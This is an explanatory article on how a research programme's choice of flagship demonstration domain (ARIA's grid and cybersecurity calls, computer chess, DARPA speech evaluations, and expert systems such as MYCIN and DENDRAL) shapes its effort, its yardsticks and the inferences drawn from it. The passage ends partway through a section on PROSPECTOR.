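# How the choice of flagship demonstration domains steers technical research programmes

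## What a flagship demonstration domain is

A flagship demonstration domain is the task or field that a research programme selects to show funders and the public that its methods work. In August 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of ambitious research, called for demonstrations of safe AI in fields such as power grids and railway signalling. The call, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), excluded verified software because the AI community already thought it possible and valuable. By May 2026 the programme behind the call had made cybersecurity its first showcase, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) offered £20 million for security software with proofs attached.

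Engineers produce verified software through formal verification. They write a specification of what a program must and must not do, then prove with machine-checked mathematics that the program meets it. The proof covers only what is in the specification, so an attacker can still use a way in that the engineers forgot. For this reason, ARIA also wanted to pay an independent team to attack the software that the other teams had verified.

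Choosing a power grid as the flagship demonstration domain leads to very different research than choosing a firewall. To prove anything about a grid, researchers have to describe weather, demand and physical equipment in equations, while for a firewall they mostly have to describe code. The choice therefore settles much of whom to hire and which tools to build before the programme has any results.

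A domain becomes a flagship when the people running a programme ask others to judge them by their results in it. Many researchers work on chess or on grids with no audience in mind, and for them the domain is not a flagship. A flagship demonstration usually has a pass mark, a stated result that counts as success, such as beating the world champion or finishing the course.

### Benchmarks, testbeds, pilots and prize contests

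*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets and a metric (a rule that summarises performance as a single number) that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. The best-known example is probably ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs on which programs compete to name the object in each picture. People often use the word more loosely, for any prominent AI task.

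A benchmark score depends on more than the method. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) writes it as S(F; B, Π, T, C), where F is the method, B is the construction of the benchmark (its data, targets and metric), Π is the evaluation protocol, T is how the researchers tuned and selected their model, and C is the resources that the rules allow. Two teams can report the same S with a very different T or C, in which case the equal scores mean little. A flagship demonstration depends on the same things, but often nobody holds them fixed; for example, two trials run a week apart on a live grid will have different weather.

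A testbed is a place to experiment, and it need not produce a verdict. *Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated robot in a simulated world that changes unpredictably. Researchers can adjust both, for instance by changing how fast the world changes, and see which way of reasoning works better.

A pilot is a trial with real users doing their real work. For example, a grid operator might let a new program balance supply and demand in one county for a month, with engineers ready to take over. The operator would learn things that no dataset contains, such as whether the night-shift staff trust the program.

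A prize contest pays whoever first meets a stated condition or whoever performs best at the event. Scientific American described one AI test that offered $25,000 for the first system to win. Contest organisers have to define winning in advance, whereas people running a pilot can leave the definition of success vague.

A single task can fill several of these roles. Grid balancing, one of the fields ARIA had in mind in 2024, is an example. The agency planned to fund about ten teams for what it called pilots. In this first phase, though, the teams would mostly study what customers needed, gather data and write specifications by hand for a series of problems running from simple to complex. Those specifications would double as benchmarks for the whole programme, and the groups building the mathematical tools would also get the simpler problems to use as a testbed. Each team had to establish that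 its domain would make a good demonstration. ARIA hoped that by 2028 an operator would be using the result in practice, which would be a pilot in the full sense. There was no prize, unless one counts funding for the second phase, which ARIA expected to give to only two to four teams.

ARIA promised to tailor the programme's AI systems to these problems. That is sensible if the aim is to solve them, but a high score on the problems a system was built for is weak evidence of how well it would do on others.

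### Tractability, payoff and technology pull

Programmes tend to defend their choice of domain on one of three grounds, or on some mixture of them.

Tractability is how far researchers can solve a task with the methods, data and time they have. Claude Shannon, the mathematician who published the first article on programming a computer to play chess, liked the game for its tractability. According to Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, Shannon argued that the moves and goal of chess are sharply defined, and that the game is hard enough to be interesting without being hopeless. Chess also suits a digital machine because a position fits on a grid of 64 squares.

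Payoff is what a success would be worth to somebody. It matters most where a customer is paying, as companies did for expert systems. These programs imitate a specialist's judgement in one narrow field by applying rules that engineers have collected from specialists, mostly of the form "if this, then that". If an expert system works out which parts a customer's computer order needs, the manufacturer can count the money saved each time the program catches a mistake. In its 2024 call, ARIA asked for domains where successful deployment would be worth billions of pounds in total.

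Technology pull means choosing a demanding application so that its requirements prompt new research. The approach is often defended at DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which pays universities and companies on behalf of the US Department of Defense for research that may well fail. Suppose DARPA asks for a truck that drives itself across a desert. The truck has to detect a ditch in time to stop, so researchers have to improve lidar, a sensor that measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing their return. The hope is that the better lidar will be useful beyond the truck. *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis by Ammann, the director of ARIA's programme, is partly based on the same reasoning. Ammann looks for domains with a large social or economic return that also reveal or push the frontier of what AI can help to prove.

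The criteria for choosing a flagship domain conflict more than programme documents tend to show. In 2024 ARIA wanted domains whose main difficulty was that "there's just a lot of moving parts", rather than unsolved science. It also wanted an existing way of doing the job to compare with the new system. Both criteria test tractability, and a domain that meets them easily may not prompt much new research. Yet ARIA rejected verified software because it was too obviously feasible. So ARIA's ideal was a fairly narrow set of domains that experts understood well but doubted AI could handle safely.

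Of the reasons for choosing a domain, tractability requires the most caution. If a programme is more likely to choose a domain where its method works well, success there will overstate how well the method works in general. This error is called domain selection bias. Choosing a domain for its payoff need not cause it, since a valuable problem can be easy or hard. Choosing one for its pull may even have the opposite effect, because a programme that wants to stretch its methods will look for a domain where they fall short.

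Researchers do not always choose a domain for the reasons they state. Raji and colleagues concluded that the tasks in benchmarks claiming to measure general abilities look like "samples of convenience", assembled from whatever the team had within reach. Chess was also attractive partly because it was convenient. Ensmenger notes that it came with a technical literature, international competitions, keen amateurs and a good notation for recording games. These made chess tractable in a sense, but more by making the researchers' work easier than through the nature of the problem.

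### Effort, yardstick and inference

Once a programme has chosen a flagship domain, the choice can affect effort (where money, people and tools go), the yardstick (what counts as a result) and inference (what people conclude about other domains). These effects are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence. For example, a domain may or may not mislead people about what the methods can do, whether it takes half a field's budget or almost none of it.

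The best-known claim about how a flagship domain affects research effort concerns chess. Ensmenger compares chess to the fruit fly, *Drosophila*, which geneticists adopted early in the twentieth century. Research on how traits pass from parent to offspring flourished, while embryology was neglected. He argues that chess affected AI similarly, because searching deeply through possible moves won tournaments and distracted researchers from methods with wider use. This is a historian's plausible judgement about what would have happened otherwise. Testing it would require budgets, job counts and publications by topic from before and after chess took hold. It would also require a comparison group with similar money and machines that didn't work on chess, to see whether it made more progress.

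The comparison matters because funding and tools can change for reasons unrelated to the flagship. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that manufacturers developed graphics chips to draw images quickly, and that these chips later made it practical to train large neural networks. AI researchers would presumably have had much the same chips in 2012 whichever flagship they had picked. Similarly, a rise in lidar spending after a desert race would prove little about the race's influence until someone had checked what surveyors and mapmakers were buying anyway.

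Speech recognition and machine translation are the clearest examples of domains used as a yardstick. Raji and colleagues recount that from the 1980s, DARPA's sponsorship and IBM's data helped to spread the Common Task Framework, in which enrolled competitors train on public data and a referee scores what they submit. Researchers who had been updating their results twice a year could now run an evaluation every hour, and small gains on a fixed task became worth reporting. Face recognition is a rough comparison, because the American FERET programme introduced this style of testing there only from 1993. Before then, few researchers had reported how their face-recognition algorithms performed on a common set of images. So for some years speech recognition and face recognition worked under different rules, and a historian could compare what each field published.

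Published papers are only part of the evidence, though, because a yardstick also affects which work reviewers and funders reject, and rejected work leaves few traces. Lotfi and colleagues mention the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, a method in which one neural network learns to produce realistic data by trying to fool another. The paper did not claim better samples than existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough for the conference. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. The episode shows that a reviewer had a yardstick in mind, but not that the yardstick kept a good idea out.

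Machine translation is harder to interpret. Researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but statistical methods dominated until the mid-2010s, with benchmarks and software that suited them. Lotfi and colleagues take this as a sign that benchmarks can delay a change of method. They also grant that neural translation became competitive only after computing power, data and training techniques had matured, and that benchmarks did eventually confirm its success. Perhaps nothing was lost, because neural translation in 2005 would have failed by any measure. To find out, one would look for a funder who supported it through those years without requiring winning scores on the usual benchmarks, and see how far the work got.

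Inference is a different problem because it concerns whether people believed something false. Raji and colleagues argue that people often cite scores on benchmarks built for limited tasks as progress towards general vision or general language understanding. Cohn, in a chapter for the OECD, gives the example of a speech recogniser that comes within a few percentage points of human performance but still may not understand speech in arbitrary contexts. He also discusses the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Its designers meant it to defeat programs that rely on statistics from large bodies of text, so that success would indicate real understanding. Statistical programs did far better than anyone had expected, so although the pass mark had not changed, passing no longer supported the conclusion that a program understood the text.

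The evidence to look for is transfer, meaning a method's success outside the setting where its makers demonstrated it. Some of this evidence counts against the critics of benchmarks. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes an experiment with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. Researchers trained the main image-recognition architectures of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, and the architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracy figures did not carry over, and such figures fail to carry over even between similar datasets. The same essay warns that rankings are less stable on newer benchmarks that combine many tasks into one score.

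The public usually hears about a flagship demonstration as an absolute result, such as a truck crossing the desert or a program keeping the grid stable, even when the demonstration is a contest that also ranks its entrants. In the image experiments, absolute results were the kind that transferred poorly between datasets. Image datasets are much more alike than a grid and a hospital, so there is little reason to expect absolute results to transfer better between fields.

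The comparison is easier to make for inference than for effort or the yardstick, because those two would require rerunning the history of a field. For inference, a programme can take the method that succeeded in its flagship domain and try it, without further tailoring, in domains it considered but didn't choose. ARIA's 2024 call, for example, listed about twenty candidate fields, from bus routing to water treatment.

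## Computer chess and the choice of a tractable domain

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950) conceded that computer chess was perhaps of no practical importance, but he hoped that solving it would help with harder problems and lead to machines for more useful work. He listed eight possibilities, including machines that could route telephone calls, translate languages and orchestrate a melody.

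Shannon chose chess partly for its exact rules and moderate difficulty, but also for a philosophical reason. Because people generally believe that playing chess well takes thinking, a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines might think or to narrow what they mean by thinking. Ensmenger quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who narrowed the meaning after IBM's computer Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996: "I used to think chess required thought".

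No computer can solve chess by listing every possible game. Shannon estimated that a typical position allows about 30 legal moves and that a game lasts about 40 moves a side, which makes roughly 10¹²⁰ possible games. A computer that checked a million games per second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. A chess program therefore has to stop looking ahead at some point and estimate who is winning.

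### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Shannon's rough formula for evaluating a chess position gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts Black's total from White's, then adjusts for badly placed pawns and the number of legal moves each side has. A positive score means the position favours White.

Minimax chooses a move from such scores by assuming that the opponent will also choose well. Suppose White has three possible moves, Black has three replies to each, and the program looks no further. In Shannon's illustration of this case, White's moves are worth +1, −7 and −6. The following nine scores are hypothetical but give the same result.

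| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +4, +3 | +1 |
| B | −7, +5, +2 | −7 |
| C | +6, −6, +9 | −6 |

The program works backwards from Black's replies. Black wants a low score, so the program values each White move by the lowest score Black can reach in reply, as shown in the last column. White then picks the move with the highest value, which is A. The +9 after C doesn't matter because Black would never allow it. In symbols, White chooses the move i for which min_j f(i, j) is largest, where f(i, j) is the score after White's move i and Black's reply j. To look further ahead, the program adds more alternating layers of minimum and maximum.

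Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move with less work. After scoring the three replies to A, the program knows that White can be sure of at least +1. It turns to B and finds that the first reply leads to −7. B is now worth −7 at most, whatever the other two replies lead to, so the program skips them. The first reply to C scores +6, which settles nothing. The second scores −6, so C can't beat A either and the program skips the last reply. It has scored six positions instead of nine. (Alpha is the score that White can already count on, and beta is the equivalent for Black.)

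The number of positions alpha-beta can skip depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it had started with B, then C, then A, it would have had to score all nine positions. Suppose there are b moves in every position and the program looks d moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. Minimax alone scores b^d positions. With perfect ordering and an even d, alpha-beta scores only 2b^(d/2) − 1. With 30 moves per position and three moves by each side, that is about 54,000 positions instead of 729 million. At a million positions per second, the program would move in a twentieth of a second instead of twelve minutes. Real programs skip fewer positions, because perfect ordering would require identifying the best move before the search.

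Several people came up with this shortcut in the years after Shannon's paper, and the Chessprogramming wiki's *John McCarthy* dates its publication to 1961 in the United States and 1963, independently, in the Soviet Union. Its absence from the paper may help explain why Shannon underrated brute force. He predicted that a program that examines every line of play to a fixed depth, which he called Type A, would be "both slow and a weak player". He preferred Type B, which follows captures and checks until the position settles down and ignores moves that look pointless. Human masters are far more selective still. In an experiment that Shannon cites, one master considered 44 positions before choosing a move.

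### Ensmenger's argument, step by step

Ensmenger's case that chess led AI research astray has five premises:

1. Researchers adopted chess partly because it came with a ready-made culture of notation, ratings and tournaments.
2. Winning tournaments became the measure of progress.
3. Deep search was the best way to win them.
4. Researchers therefore neglected other methods and other problems.
5. Little theory came out of the work.

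His comparison with the fruit fly supports the premise about neglect. The fly suited research on inheritance, and embryology suffered as a result. If chess suited deep search in the same way, we would expect research on other kinds of intelligence to have suffered too.

In discussing why researchers adopted chess, Ensmenger points out that checkers, Nim and Go also have exact rules. But Shannon wanted a game of middling difficulty, which rules out Nim, because it has a simple formula for perfect play, and Go, because the best programs still played only at the level of advanced amateurs when Ensmenger wrote. That leaves checkers, which Arthur Samuel taught a computer to play at IBM. Chess had more prestige than checkers, and many of the mathematicians who worked on computer chess, including Shannon and Alan Turing, were keen players. So researchers probably did choose chess for cultural reasons,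 but from fewer suitable games than Ensmenger suggests.

There is good evidence that tournament results became the standard for judging chess programs. In 1958 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, valued chess programs only as attempts to simulate human thought. By 1980 the Fredkin Prize was offering $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion by any method. Chess also had numerical ratings, which let programmers show steady improvement when most AI researchers had nothing comparable to show their funders. Chess programmers noticed the change. A contributor to the *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991), a discussion at a major AI conference, complained that research using chess as a testbed had turned into research on chess.

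Programs that searched deeply won the tournaments. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, selective Type B programs were the most popular until the 1970s, when faster computers and better algorithms made Type A programs stronger. Deep Blue used 480 custom chips to score 200 million positions per second. Ensmenger sometimes treats minimax as the brute-force method, but Type B programs also use minimax to compare the positions they reach. The winning programs differed from Type B programs in how many positions they examined.

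Ensmenger adds that these programs improved linearly with the hardware. The number of positions they could search grew linearly, but the depth of search grew more slowly because each extra move multiplies the work. Even with ideal pruning and 30 legal moves per position, searching one move deeper in the same time requires a computer about five and a half times as fast (the square root of 30). Still, computers kept getting faster, so programmers could count on progress without new ideas.

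The weakest premise is that chess crowded out other work in AI. Chess programmers did largely abandon selective methods, but *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history based on 45 interviews with researchers and officials, describes a field with many competing projects. John McCarthy's group at Stanford worked on formal logic, Newell and Simon worked on human problem-solving, and others tried translation and speech. In 1963 DARPA's forerunner gave MIT $2.2 million with few conditions, much of it for Marvin Minsky's research on how simple mental modules combine into intelligence. Neural networks did fall out of favour, but Koch and Peterson trace this to a harsh 1969 book by Minsky and Seymour Papert. The most important commercial product of the period, the expert system, relied on specialists' rules instead of deep search.

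In *The Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence Research* (1991), Levinson and colleagues regretted that AI researchers did not appreciate computer chess, which they attributed partly to the chess community's focus on performance. This doesn't refute Ensmenger's claim, which is mainly about the 1970s. But showing that chess dominated AI even then would require knowing how many researchers worked on it and what share of the funding they received, and neither can be inferred from the fame of a few matches.

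### McCarthy's racing flies and the reply from game research

It is harder to say whether chess produced much theory, partly because its best-known critic, McCarthy, was so fond of it. He coined the term "artificial intelligence" and had worked on chess programs himself. In *Chess as the Drosophila of AI*, McCarthy (1990) credits the fruit-fly comparison to the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who may have needed it to placate physicists complaining about the computer time he was using on a chess match.

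McCarthy thought that chess could in principle serve AI as the fruit fly had served genetics, but that competition had spoiled it for this purpose. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a full match in 1997, McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, imagined geneticists in 1910 concentrating on breeding flies for races. They would have learned some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". His earlier *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (1989) had called for new kinds of competition, including one that severely limited how much computation a program could use, so that programmers would have to win with better ideas.

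He also gave examples of chess research that had taught people something and was not aimed at winning tournaments. A passage from the review on the Chessprogramming wiki describes how Barbara Liskov studied what chess books teach about winning certain endgames. She found that the advice is less a procedure than a way to tell whether one position is an improvement on another. McCarthy considered such comparisons an important part of human intelligence.

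The main reply to Ensmenger and McCarthy is that methods from game research later proved useful elsewhere. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. It beat Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs, while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. In 2022 DeepMind adapted the approach in AlphaTensor, which treated the search for faster ways to multiply matrices as a game and discovered new ones. Ensmenger had contrasted computer chess with the fruit fly, which population geneticists took up after interest in mapping its chromosomes had faded. Computer chess, Ensmenger wrote, had "no such second act", but AlphaZero was arguably one.

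This is a good defence of games but a weaker one of chess tournaments. Self-play owes more to checkers. Koch and Peterson describe Samuel's checkers program as the basis for reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error in pursuit of a reward. Go also mattered because brute force had failed there, so researchers had to combine search with learning, and DeepMind succeeded at Go before it turned to chess. If anything, this supports Ensmenger's suggestion that choosing Go would have led AI research in a different direction, though it doesn't show that researchers would have made progress on Go in 1970.

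In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy argues that chess programmers had neglected a specific human technique, dividing a position into parts and analysing them separately, and that a Go program must use it. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016 without having that technique programmed into it, though its neural networks may have learned something similar. McCarthy could therefore have been right about what good Go requires, but wrong that researchers would have to work out the mechanism first.

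Running a modern selective program with the computing power of 1985 would test whether chess programmers missed a better method. The limit would have to cover training as well as play, because AlphaZero needed an enormous number of practice games. If the modern program beat the champion of 1985, a better method was feasible then, but only for chess. To show that AI as a whole lost out, one would need a neglected method that could have solved other problems with the computers of the time.

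More attention to neural networks could not have produced their 2012 success in 1995. Lotfi and colleagues recount that around 2000 neural networks looked weaker on benchmarks than support vector machines, which classify examples by drawing the widest possible boundary between groups, and most researchers moved on. Then a neural network, AlexNet, won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Koch and Peterson note that its design was nearly identical to that of a network from 1989. The main difference was size, with 60 million adjustable numbers instead of 10,000, and AlexNet's makers could train it only because they had graphics chips and a huge set of labelled images.

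### Was chess a case of lock-in?

Lock-in occurs when past investment makes a domain or method hard to leave, even if another would serve better. The economist Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how this can happen by chance. His model depends on increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

Suppose chess programmers choose a method one after another. Half find deep search 2 points more useful than programs with more chess knowledge, and half find the reverse. Each earlier adopter makes a method 0.1 points more useful, for instance by sharing code. At first everyone follows their own preference. But if search happens to get more than 20 adopters ahead, its extra adopters add more than 2 points, so even programmers who prefer knowledge choose search, and the gap keeps growing. This can happen even if each adopter would have added 0.2 points to the knowledge-based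 method, and it would have served everyone better in the long run.

Computer chess had increasing returns of this kind. Minimax programs were easy to modify and hard to break, so an amateur could improve the scoring formula and leave the rest alone. Microchess, a 1976 program, fit in about a kilobyte of memory, and versions for home computers sold more than 50,000 copies. Improvements spread through clubs and tournaments, and faster chips immediately made programs stronger.

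However, Type B had the early lead, and Type A, the brute-force approach, overtook it once computers were fast enough. Brute force therefore didn't win because of a lucky start, and its success looks more like a win on merit, at least as tournaments measured it. It also wasn't especially hard to replace. Within three years of AlphaZero, Stockfish's developers had added a neural network to score positions, because it won more games. Judging programs by tournament results proved more durable than brute force, since tournaments kept their ratings and their public whichever method was winning. But tournaments did little to keep AI researchers in general working on chess, and IBM dismantled Deep Blue straight after the 1997 match.

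### The speech-recognition evaluations

DARPA's evaluations of speech recognition are the best argument that a shared task and a score can improve a field. Before them, researchers in language technology mostly judged one another's demonstrations by eye. An interviewee in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) recalled that the performance metric was "Oh my God it does that?" Funders had also lost patience. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline.

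According to Koch and Peterson, the DARPA programme manager Allen Sears proposed what became the Common Task Framework in 1985, when the budget for speech research was small. Teams would compete to transcribe recordings that were new to their programs, and the team that got the most words right would win the grant. Everyone had to share their methods. Charles Wayne, another DARPA manager, ran the first competition in 1987 between two systems. Carnegie Mellon University's system used hand-written rules, while the company BBN used a hidden Markov model, which calculates the words most likely to have produced a series of sounds. BBN won narrowly, to general surprise. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical model beat the rules decisively.

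The result settled an argument that had gone on for years. Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, but one of BBN's scientists recalled that linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". *More than Marketing?* (2024) also credits the evaluations with making it easier for newcomers to enter the field, by giving them a clear goal and a defined task. The evaluations' benefit to speech recognition is hard to separate from that of faster computers and more recorded speech, which the statistical models needed. But the competition gave sceptics a reason to take the models seriously.

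Chess, like DARPA's speech recognition evaluations, had a clear score that favoured a method many theorists considered crude. But DARPA required teams to publish how their systems worked, whereas IBM never explained Deep Blue to researchers' satisfaction. The speech evaluations also used unfamiliar recordings, which tested whether a program could cope with new speakers and sentences, a modest form of transfer. Statistical methods went on to succeed in translation and other language tasks, while minimax with deep search was of little use outside games.

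### Do benchmarks narrow research?

Koch and Peterson argue that the same style of evaluation later narrowed machine learning. When a paper's significance depends on beating the best existing score, the safest choice for a researcher is to improve the current best method slightly. To check this, they searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues, published between 1993 and 2018, for keywords from five approaches. The number of papers on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, rose sharply from 2013. The rates for the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of a growing field shrank.

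The timing suggests that benchmarks alone didn't narrow the field. For about 25 years after the first speech competition, machine learning had both benchmarks and a mix of methods, including decision trees, support vector machines and Bayesian models. Koch and Peterson explain that these methods were about equally accurate at the time and that reviewers also cared about theory and efficiency. The field narrowed once graphics chips and large datasets gave one method a lasting advantage. Koch and Peterson say it is impossible to answer whether such a "monoculture" produces knowledge better or worse than basic science, but they credit it with AI's most dramatic progress.

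In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) also find that the narrowing came late. They took the ten most distinctive words from the abstract of each of 7.2 million computer science papers and measured how unevenly attention was spread over those words. Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all words get equal use and approaches 1 when a few get nearly all of it. The coefficient stayed flat from 1990 until 2017, through the spread of benchmarks in the 1990s and the arrival of AlexNet, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. The rise began in the year that Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. This suggests that the narrowing came from researchers being drawn to a very successful method, though benchmarks presumably helped to show how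 successful it was.

Researchers now use so many benchmarks that it is hard to argue a few dominate. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogued the 231 benchmarks that 11 major AI builders highlighted in 139 model releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one builder's releases. A few were common, such as GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Benchmarks for AI that works with satellite images and maps are even more scattered. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) found 401 benchmarks in 152 papers, and the number that appeared in only one paper grew from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025.

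Some specialities do fit the older picture. *LAND* (2026) examined datasets for neuromorphic computing, which imitates the way nerve cells signal, and found that citations were more concentrated in 2025 than ever before, with a Gini coefficient of 0.65. But scattered benchmarks have drawbacks too. If companies choose different tests, nobody can compare their models properly, and each company can highlight its most favourable results. The speech evaluations avoided this problem because DARPA chose the test.

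Counting benchmarks can also hide how similar their tasks are. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, to US occupations. The tasks clustered overwhelmingly in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of workers. Management accounted for 1.4% of the examples and law for 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. Wang and colleagues attribute this to "methodological convenience", since benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to state and check. Shannon chose chess for much the same reasons, but in his time managers and lawyers did not yet work on computers.

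## The first expert systems and the choice of a profitable domain

Edward Feigenbaum's Heuristic Programming Project at Stanford University introduced expert systems around 1965. While chess programmers prepared for tournaments, his group looked for problems that people already paid specialists to solve. According to LIMSWiki's *Expert system*, the researchers wanted domains where expertise was complex and highly valued, such as identifying organic molecules and diagnosing infections. Feigenbaum thought that intelligent programs "derive their power from the knowledge they possess", and much less from their method of reasoning.

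If Feigenbaum was right, the choice of domain matters more for an expert system than for a chess program. A programmer can reuse a chess program's minimax search for checkers by supplying the new rules and a new scoring formula. But an expert system for infections is useless to a computer manufacturer until somebody replaces all its medical knowledge, which can take months or years of work with specialists.

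### How rules lead to a conclusion

An expert system keeps its rules in a knowledge base, separate from the inference engine, the part of the program that applies them. One of the best-known examples is MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics. Suppose it has to treat a patient with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, and has these three rules (simplified, with hypothetical numbers):

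1. If the patient had headaches for more than a week before admission, the infection began slowly (certainty 0.8).
2. If the infection began slowly and no bacteria are visible in the spinal fluid, the cause is tuberculosis (certainty 0.6).
3. If the certainty of tuberculosis is above 0.2, prescribe drugs that act against tuberculosis.

The program starts from its goal of choosing the drugs. Rule 3 is relevant but requires a certainty for tuberculosis. Rule 2 can provide one if the program first establishes how the infection began. Rule 1 can establish that from how long the headaches lasted. No other rule can work out this duration, so the program asks the doctor. The doctor types "ten days" and adds that the laboratory saw no bacteria.

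The program then works back up the chain. Rule 1 gives a slow start a certainty of 0.8. The program multiplies the certainty of rule 2's least certain condition by the certainty of the rule itself, which gives the rule's conclusion a certainty of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. That is above 0.2, so rule 3 applies and the prescription includes drugs for tuberculosis.

A second piece of evidence can strengthen the same conclusion. If the patient lives with someone who has tuberculosis, another rule might support the diagnosis with a certainty of 0.5. MYCIN combines two supporting certainties x and y as x + y(1 − x), so the total becomes 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74. These numbers look like probabilities but don't obey all the same laws. For example, two rules that rely on the same symptom will count it twice. MYCIN's developers accepted this because specialists could say roughly how strong a rule was, while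 the statistics needed to calculate probabilities properly rarely existed.

Doctors could also ask MYCIN to justify its advice, and it would show the rules it had used. Chess programs offered nothing comparable, since a list of the millions of positions a program had scored would explain very little.

### DENDRAL, MYCIN and agreement with specialists

DENDRAL, the first of the Stanford systems, worked out the structure of organic molecules. Chemists can often find out which atoms a molecule contains without knowing how they are joined. The formula C₃H₈O, for example, fits three molecules: two alcohols and an ether. A chemist can tell them apart with a mass spectrometer, which breaks up the molecules and measures the masses of the fragments. A strong signal at mass 31 points to the alcohol 1-propanol, which readily produces a fragment of that mass. DENDRAL generated structures that fitted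 the formula and used rules of this kind to discard those that didn't fit the measurements. Chemists can choose among three structures without a program, but larger formulas can fit many more, such as the 366,319 structures that fit C₂₀H₄₂.

Determining molecular structure was a good domain for a first demonstration. A compound's formula limited the possible answers, and the researchers could test DENDRAL on compounds whose structure chemists already knew, so judging its results hardly depended on anyone's opinion. Chemists later used its structure generator in their own research. The Stanford group also built Meta-DENDRAL, which derived new rules from measurements instead of interviews, so the chemistry project contributed to early machine learning research.

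The standard for MYCIN's success was more debatable, because doctors often disagree about treatment. They may have to prescribe before the laboratory has identified the germ, and the choice depends on the patient's age, injuries and other illnesses. MYCIN's developers wanted its prescriptions to be as reliable as a specialist's. An early test on blood infections gave encouraging results, but it was not blinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore ran a blinded test on meningitis, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979).

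A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult past cases from a county hospital. Five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a trainee doctor and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries that MYCIN received. MYCIN's own prescription and the treatment the patient had actually been given brought the total to ten per case. Eight specialists from outside Stanford then judged every prescription without knowing who had written it or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

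| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases where most judges approved (of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable germ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

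MYCIN came first with 65%, while the five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%. But MYCIN beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80. Even if all 80 ratings were independent, the standard error of MYCIN's score would be about 5 percentage points, since √(0.65 × 0.35 / 80) ≈ 0.053. The true uncertainty is larger because the ratings covered only ten patients. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers, but that comparison included the student. The study is good evidence that MYCIN could prescribe about as well as specialists for this one disease, and weaker evidence that it was better.

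The specialists' own low scores suggest a problem with the pass mark. Three of the Stanford specialists were qualified to be judges themselves, yet the judges often rejected their prescriptions. In one case, MYCIN and four of the judges chose penicillin. The other four judges added a second antibiotic and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable, although penicillin proved effective against the germ. A program's agreement with experts therefore depends partly on which experts the researchers ask.

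MYCIN never entered routine care. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't established whether doctors would accept it, whether patients would benefit, what it would cost or who would be legally responsible. The study also did not involve examining patients, because somebody had already written down the relevant facts. In a real consultation, the doctor would have had to type them in at a terminal, and few hospitals had electronic records that could have supplied them. It is hard to say which of these obstacles mattered most, but none of them has much to do with the quality of MYCIN's prescriptions.

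### PROSPECTOR and the molybdenum at Mount Tolman

PROSPECTOR, built at the Californian research institute SRI, advised geologists on where to look for ore. Hart, one of its designers, explained in *Computer-Based Consultation System for Mineral Exploration* (1979) that the team chose this domain because exploration is risky and depends heavily on judgement. A panel of highly experienced geologists examining every prospect would plausibly overlook fewer deposits. No company could afford such a panel, but a program might provide some of its knowledge.

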